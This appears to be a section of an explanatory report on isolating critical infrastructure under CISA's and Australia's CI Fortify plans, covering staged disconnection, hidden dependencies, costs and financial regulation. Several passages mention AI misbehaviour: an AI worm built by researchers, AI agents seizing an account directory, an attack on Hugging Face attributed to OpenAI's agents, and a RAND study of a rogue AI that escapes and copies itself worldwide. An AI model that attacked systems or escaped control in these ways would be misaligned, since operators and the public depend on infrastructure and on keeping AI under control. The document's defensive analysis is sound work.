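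The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how well protected these organisations are. A company that only separates its guest Wi-Fi from its office computers could truthfully answer yes. So could the large infrastructure operator that CISA and the US Coast Guard examined in 2025, where ordinary office accounts could reach the zone containing the control systems. Akamai has a reason to stress the gap between the two figures, because the organisations in that gap are potential customers.

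The US National Security Agency (NSA) has no such product to sell, and its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists insufficient segmentation, default settings and inadequate monitoring among the problems that the agency's testers and defenders keep finding. The guide gives no percentages, and the networks the NSA examines are mostly military or belong to military suppliers. The agency tells organisations to start with a list of their equipment, stronger sign-in checks and patches, and to build towards segmentation afterwards. That order is sensible because administrators cannot write rules for machines they do not know about.

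None of this shows whether an organisation could keep working if it closed all its outside connections. Several governments have begun asking operators of essential services to find out.

### The CI Fortify plan

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published the first version, *CI Fortify* (2025). It asked operators to identify which of their operational technology was vital to an essential service, and to prepare to isolate it for three months and rebuild it if necessary. CISA launched a US programme with the same name on 5 May 2026. In July, the Australian agency, CISA and other allied agencies published detailed instructions for isolation, which New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC NZ) also issued as *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026).

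The plan is for war or a severe international crisis. US officials fear that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to discourage interference in an invasion of Taiwan, and the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon appeared to be preparing for such sabotage. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that telephone, Internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that intruders will already have some access to their operational technology. A utility prepared for those conditions would also be better able to withstand a long cloud outage or a faulty AI model that its provider could not quickly withdraw.

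CISA advises operators to start planning for isolation by identifying the customers they must keep supplying. A water company might list a hospital, a military base and the fire service, then decide how much water it must deliver to them each day. Next, it would work out which pumps, controllers and computers it needs to meet that target, and what those machines depend on. Finally, it would change its procedures and equipment so that staff could run this smaller system safely for "weeks to months" without outside help. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) adds that operators should set up backup ways to reach the federal agency responsible for their sector.

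Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that an electricity company can supply one customer before another when capacity is short, but that water systems are not built to do this. The water company in the example might therefore have to keep much more of its network running than the hospital and the base alone would need.

### From separation to isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means vital systems share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, with other networks. Isolation means staff can disconnect those systems and keep them working. Separation has to come first, because if a power company's control system and payroll program run on the same physical server, unplugging the server's network cable would cut off both.

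The agencies ask operators to record every connection to a vital system, including links to cloud services, suppliers and neighbouring utilities. For each one, the operator notes who owns it, what information it carries, and how long the service could do without it. Staff need these records to choose which connections to cut and to predict what will stop working as a result.

They then prepare to cut the connections in stages. The guide's example is a fictional electricity transmission company:

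1. It stops remote workers from reaching the operational technology.
2. It stops remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all links between operational technology and other company systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other utilities' operational technology.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. The early stages cause little disruption and close routes that many intruders use, while the last stage might force engineers to coordinate with the grid operator by telephone. Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the Australian agency, described full isolation as "probably the last measure of resilience" in iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*.

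After disconnecting, staff must check that the vital systems are isolated. They inspect the routing tables, which list the paths that network traffic can take, and run programs that repeatedly try to connect across the gap. These checks guard against someone reconnecting the networks by accident or an intruder doing so deliberately.

Many organisations use a weaker substitute, virtual local area networks (VLANs), which are software barriers that divide the machines on shared switches into separate groups. The agencies consider VLANs and similar settings only minimally effective and accept them as a temporary measure. Anyone who gains control of the switches can remove the barriers, much as the Polish attackers could have rewritten the firewall rules at wind farms.

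Some operators cannot separate everything. A railway or gas network may stretch over hundreds of kilometres and rent its communication lines from a telephone company. The agencies recommend encrypting that traffic with dedicated devices and treating the telephone company's network as potentially hostile. Encryption stops an intruder on the line from reading or changing commands, but the operator can still lose the link if the telephone company's network fails. On 8 July 2026, an outage at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria.

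### Hidden dependencies

Staff may not discover that a control system depends on outside services until they disconnect it. CISA singles out licensing servers, which check that a customer has paid for a program. If an engineer replaces a damaged control computer during isolation and restores its software from a backup, the software may not start because it cannot reach the manufacturer's licensing server over the Internet. The operator could avoid this by arranging an offline licence or keeping a spare computer with the software already activated.

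The manufacturer has to agree to some of these arrangements. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA wants suppliers to identify the contracts and licences that could prevent isolation. For electricity companies, POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* also points to cloud-connected control systems and protective equipment that suppliers manage remotely. A company that relies on either may be far from meeting CISA's goals.

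The allied guide lists other services that plants often share with the rest of the business, including account directories, backups, digital certificates and clocks. Some of these would fail only after weeks. An ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or two a day. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions by 1.7 seconds a day would be 24 seconds apart after a week and just over five minutes apart after 90 days. Windows networks normally refuse a sign-in when the clocks differ by more than five minutes, so a plant without its own time source could pass a one-week test but then lock out its operators after about 90 days. A certificate with 60 days left would cause trouble sooner if staff could not renew it.

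Small chances of an oversight add up. If an isolated plant needs 12 supporting services, and its engineers have a 95 per cent chance of providing each one correctly, the chance that all 12 work is only about 54 per cent. If tests raise the figure for each service to 99 per cent, the chance that all 12 work rises to about 89 per cent.

The agencies recommend regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss what it needs from another. "If you haven’t tested it, you don’t really know if it’s going to work," said Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist in industrial control systems, in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He suggested starting with something small, such as checking whether employees can reach one another by backup methods. Full tests are riskier because a failed test at a working plant could cause the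 interruption the plan is meant to prevent.

Ukrainian engineers isolated electrical substations by hand during Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016. They improvised, and many of their substations still had equipment that people could work manually. A newer plant might have neither manual switches nor enough staff who remember how to use them.

### Intruders already inside

In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the head of a security company objects that disconnecting a network does not stop an intruder who is already in it. The objection is strong because CISA itself assumes that intruders will have some access.

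Disconnection cuts off an intruder who works remotely, as the attackers at the smaller Polish heating plant did. It would not stop a program that can act by itself, as Stuxnet did. An attacker could even write a program that starts destroying files when it loses its Internet connection.

To prepare for recovery in case isolation fails, CISA says operators should document how their systems work, keep copies of important files, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. If engineers rebuild a computer while the network is still open, an intruder may take it over again. Isolation keeps new intruders out during the repairs, but staff still have to find every infected machine, and they can miss one, as Guan and colleagues did with a copy of their AI worm.

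Recovery is the less developed part of the plan. In September 2026, CISA and its allies were still assessing whether operators could isolate and restore their systems, and had published no figures on how many succeeded. They planned to use the results to write practical advice.

Internal barriers are the other defence against an intruder inside the plant. On 8 October the NSA published *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*, mainly for the military and its suppliers. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the agency wants operators to apply zero trust inside their plants to make it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another. It announced no deadline and acknowledged that old equipment may not support the necessary controls.

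ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also said attackers are using AI to find targets and write attack programs faster. Operators are adding AI to their plants for efficiency, which gives attackers new ways in.

Zero trust can conflict with isolation if the service that approves requests runs in the cloud. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, raised a version of this problem in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*. He advised agencies to register contractors locally in advance. The operator would also need its own copy of the access rules and someone on site who can change them.

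### The costs of isolation

Isolated computers fall further behind on security updates the longer the isolation lasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* notes that even in normal times, operators of industrial equipment may have few chances to install updates, because stopping a machine interrupts the service. Staff can carry updates in on removable drives, but the computers that check those drives for malware may also be out of date.

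Disconnection also stops outside experts from monitoring the plant. A small utility may pay a security company in another city to monitor its network. After disconnection, that company receives no alerts unless the utility has kept a one-way link such as a data diode. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt a system, for example by blocking replies that some programs need before they can continue.

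Manual work needs many more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. A utility that normally controls ten sites from one room would need about 42 employees to keep one person at each site. It may manage with fewer if staff can visit some sites only twice a day, but it has to train them before a crisis. During the crisis, other utilities may be competing for the same engineers, spare parts and fuel.

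Disconnection can also remove the best AI defences. The most capable models usually run in the cloud, so an isolated operator may have to rely on a smaller one on its own equipment. On the enterprise range used by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker took over about twice as many machines when a smaller model was defending. However, those tests did not involve an isolated plant, and cutting the attacker's connection might help more than a better defender would. An isolated operator also loses access to repairs that the provider can make for every customer at once.

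The two programmes rely mostly on persuasion. The Australian agency cannot enforce its advice, and Hutchison accepts that operators will have to spend money on new designs. She hopes they will include the work in multi-year investment plans. In the United States, CISA is assessing some operators directly, but layoffs and forced relocations have affected the regional offices that are supposed to do much of this work. As of May, the government had approved 329 new employees for the agency.

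The US advice is not binding, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks operators will find it hard to ignore after an incident, because regulators, insurers and courts may ask why they did not follow it. The firm sells help with such preparations, but its argument is plausible. A utility that had never tested isolation would struggle to justify that after the government had told it to assume an attack.

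### Permanent isolation and disconnection on demand

A permanently isolated plant has these disadvantages all the time. A plant that disconnects only when needed keeps its access to suppliers, updates and outside monitoring in normal times, and its main costs are the separate equipment and the tests.

Permanent isolation can cost much more than occasional disconnection. Suppose isolation costs a utility an extra $10,000 a day. Permanent isolation then costs $3.65 million a year, while disconnecting for 90 days once every ten years and holding a two-day test every year costs an average of $110,000 a year. To justify the extra cost, permanent isolation would have to prevent at least $3.5 million more damage a year. The true difference in cost would probably be smaller, because staff who always work in isolation would find cheaper ways to do it.

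Disconnection on demand has a different weakness, which is that someone has to act in time. It works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to disconnect < time the attacker needs

In one of the tests by Balassone and colleagues, an AI agent took over a company's whole account directory in 84 minutes. Suppose staff notice such an attack after 30 minutes, managers take two hours to agree on a response, and engineers need 15 minutes to cut the connections. The connections are then cut after 165 minutes, far too late. If the managers have already agreed on a trigger and need only ten minutes to confirm it, the connections are cut after 55 minutes. In the test itself, the defending AI model never noticed the attack, so a faster decision would not have helped.

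A program could disconnect the plant automatically, but it would sometimes be wrong. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, a company that sells network access controls, told the same conference as Chin that automatic repairs common in office networks could interrupt something as important as a military base's clean water. An attacker who learned what triggers the program could also set it off deliberately to disrupt the plant's service. Automatic action is easier to justify for the early stages of a graduated plan. If a program wrongly blocks remote access for an hour, some engineers lose time, but the plant keeps supplying water.

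Time is less of a problem when staff have enough warning to disconnect before the danger reaches them. A government might warn of war weeks before it starts, or a cloud provider might announce that a faulty model is spreading bad settings. But disconnecting then would be too late to keep out an intruder who had entered months earlier, which permanent isolation might have done.

An operator can make a different choice for each system. It could permanently isolate the safety equipment that shuts down a dangerous process, since that equipment seldom needs outside help. It could send readings from the plant through a data diode and keep supplier connections closed except during agreed repairs. The rest of the control system could stay connected until one of the triggers occurs.

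Hutchison told iTnews that a company might manage for a week or two without a link to its billing system, but that three months would affect the business. Under the three-month target, managers must decide what they would do about unpaid bills, expired contracts and exhausted staff. Plans should also cover reconnection, because a computer that has missed three months of updates is most exposed when it returns to the network. Staff should update it and check it for intruders before reconnecting it.

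### Financial regulators and shared providers

Unlike a water company, which can run its pumps without the Internet, a bank needs connections to other banks to send payments. Financial regulators have therefore concentrated on supervising the shared providers.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, European regulators decide which technology suppliers are critical, based on how many important financial firms depend on them, what those firms use them for and how hard they would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Regulators can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover,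 for up to six months. For a provider with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day.

DORA also requires financial firms to consider how heavily they rely on one supplier and to have a way to leave it. It does not limit a provider's market share or require firms to use two clouds. Regulators could find a weakness in a provider's control plane that no single customer would be allowed to examine, but if the provider did not fix it, an outage would still affect as many banks as before.

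Britain has a similar system. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the financial regulators then set standards for the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. The rules took effect in January 2025. When the AWS outage disrupted some British banks that October, the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, so the standards did not yet apply to any.

Neither system deals fully with a shared AI model. In December 2025 the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned in an analysis of AI that a small number of AI suppliers and similar models could lead many firms to react in the same way. If 50 investment funds used models that misread the same news, they might all sell the same shares within minutes. This could happen even if every computer was working and a firewall separated the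 funds.

The advisers suggested measures such as better disclosure of AI use, changes to capital and liquidity rules, and trading halts. A trading halt is a form of disconnection on demand that gives people time to check whether the models are right, but it also stops investors who have good reasons to trade.

### Shutting down the Internet

Governments might want to disconnect far more than one plant if an AI system escaped and copied itself around the world. Michael Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three drastic responses: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global Internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system. Vermeer found that all three might fail and could do severe harm themselves.

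The Internet has no central switch, so governments would have to persuade or force most of the tens of thousands of organisations that run its component networks to act together. They could withdraw the routes that networks announce to one another, disable the domain name system or disconnect major cables. Each method would leave some links working. Copies of the AI with their own hardware could keep running, as could a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, and might spread again after the Internet returned.

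A shutdown would also hurt the people trying to respond. Engineers could not download a repair or use cloud-based tools, and hospitals that keep their records online would lose access to them. The harm would be much smaller if hospitals and utilities had already learned to work in isolation. Preparations like CI Fortify could therefore make a wider shutdown less destructive, even though they are meant for threats from hostile governments.

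Vermeer assumed that the AI had already spread widely and that people could no longer control it. His conclusions therefore do not apply to an earlier stage, when a provider might still be able to close accounts or switch off a data centre. His analysis is also theoretical, since nobody can safely test a global shutdown.

RAND has used exercises to study how officials might make such decisions. In one called Robot Insurgency, participants played senior US officials responding to AI agents' cyberattacks on infrastructure. They did not know at first who was responsible, and their response depended heavily on the answer. A government might threaten another state that had launched the agents, but threats would be useless if no one controlled the agents.

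A discussion of this kind cannot show how often real officials would choose correctly. It does raise the practical problem that defenders may have to contain an attack before they know its source, as Hugging Face later did with the attack by OpenAI's agents. Utilities can disconnect without knowing the source if their triggers depend on what is happening to their systems rather than on who is behind it.
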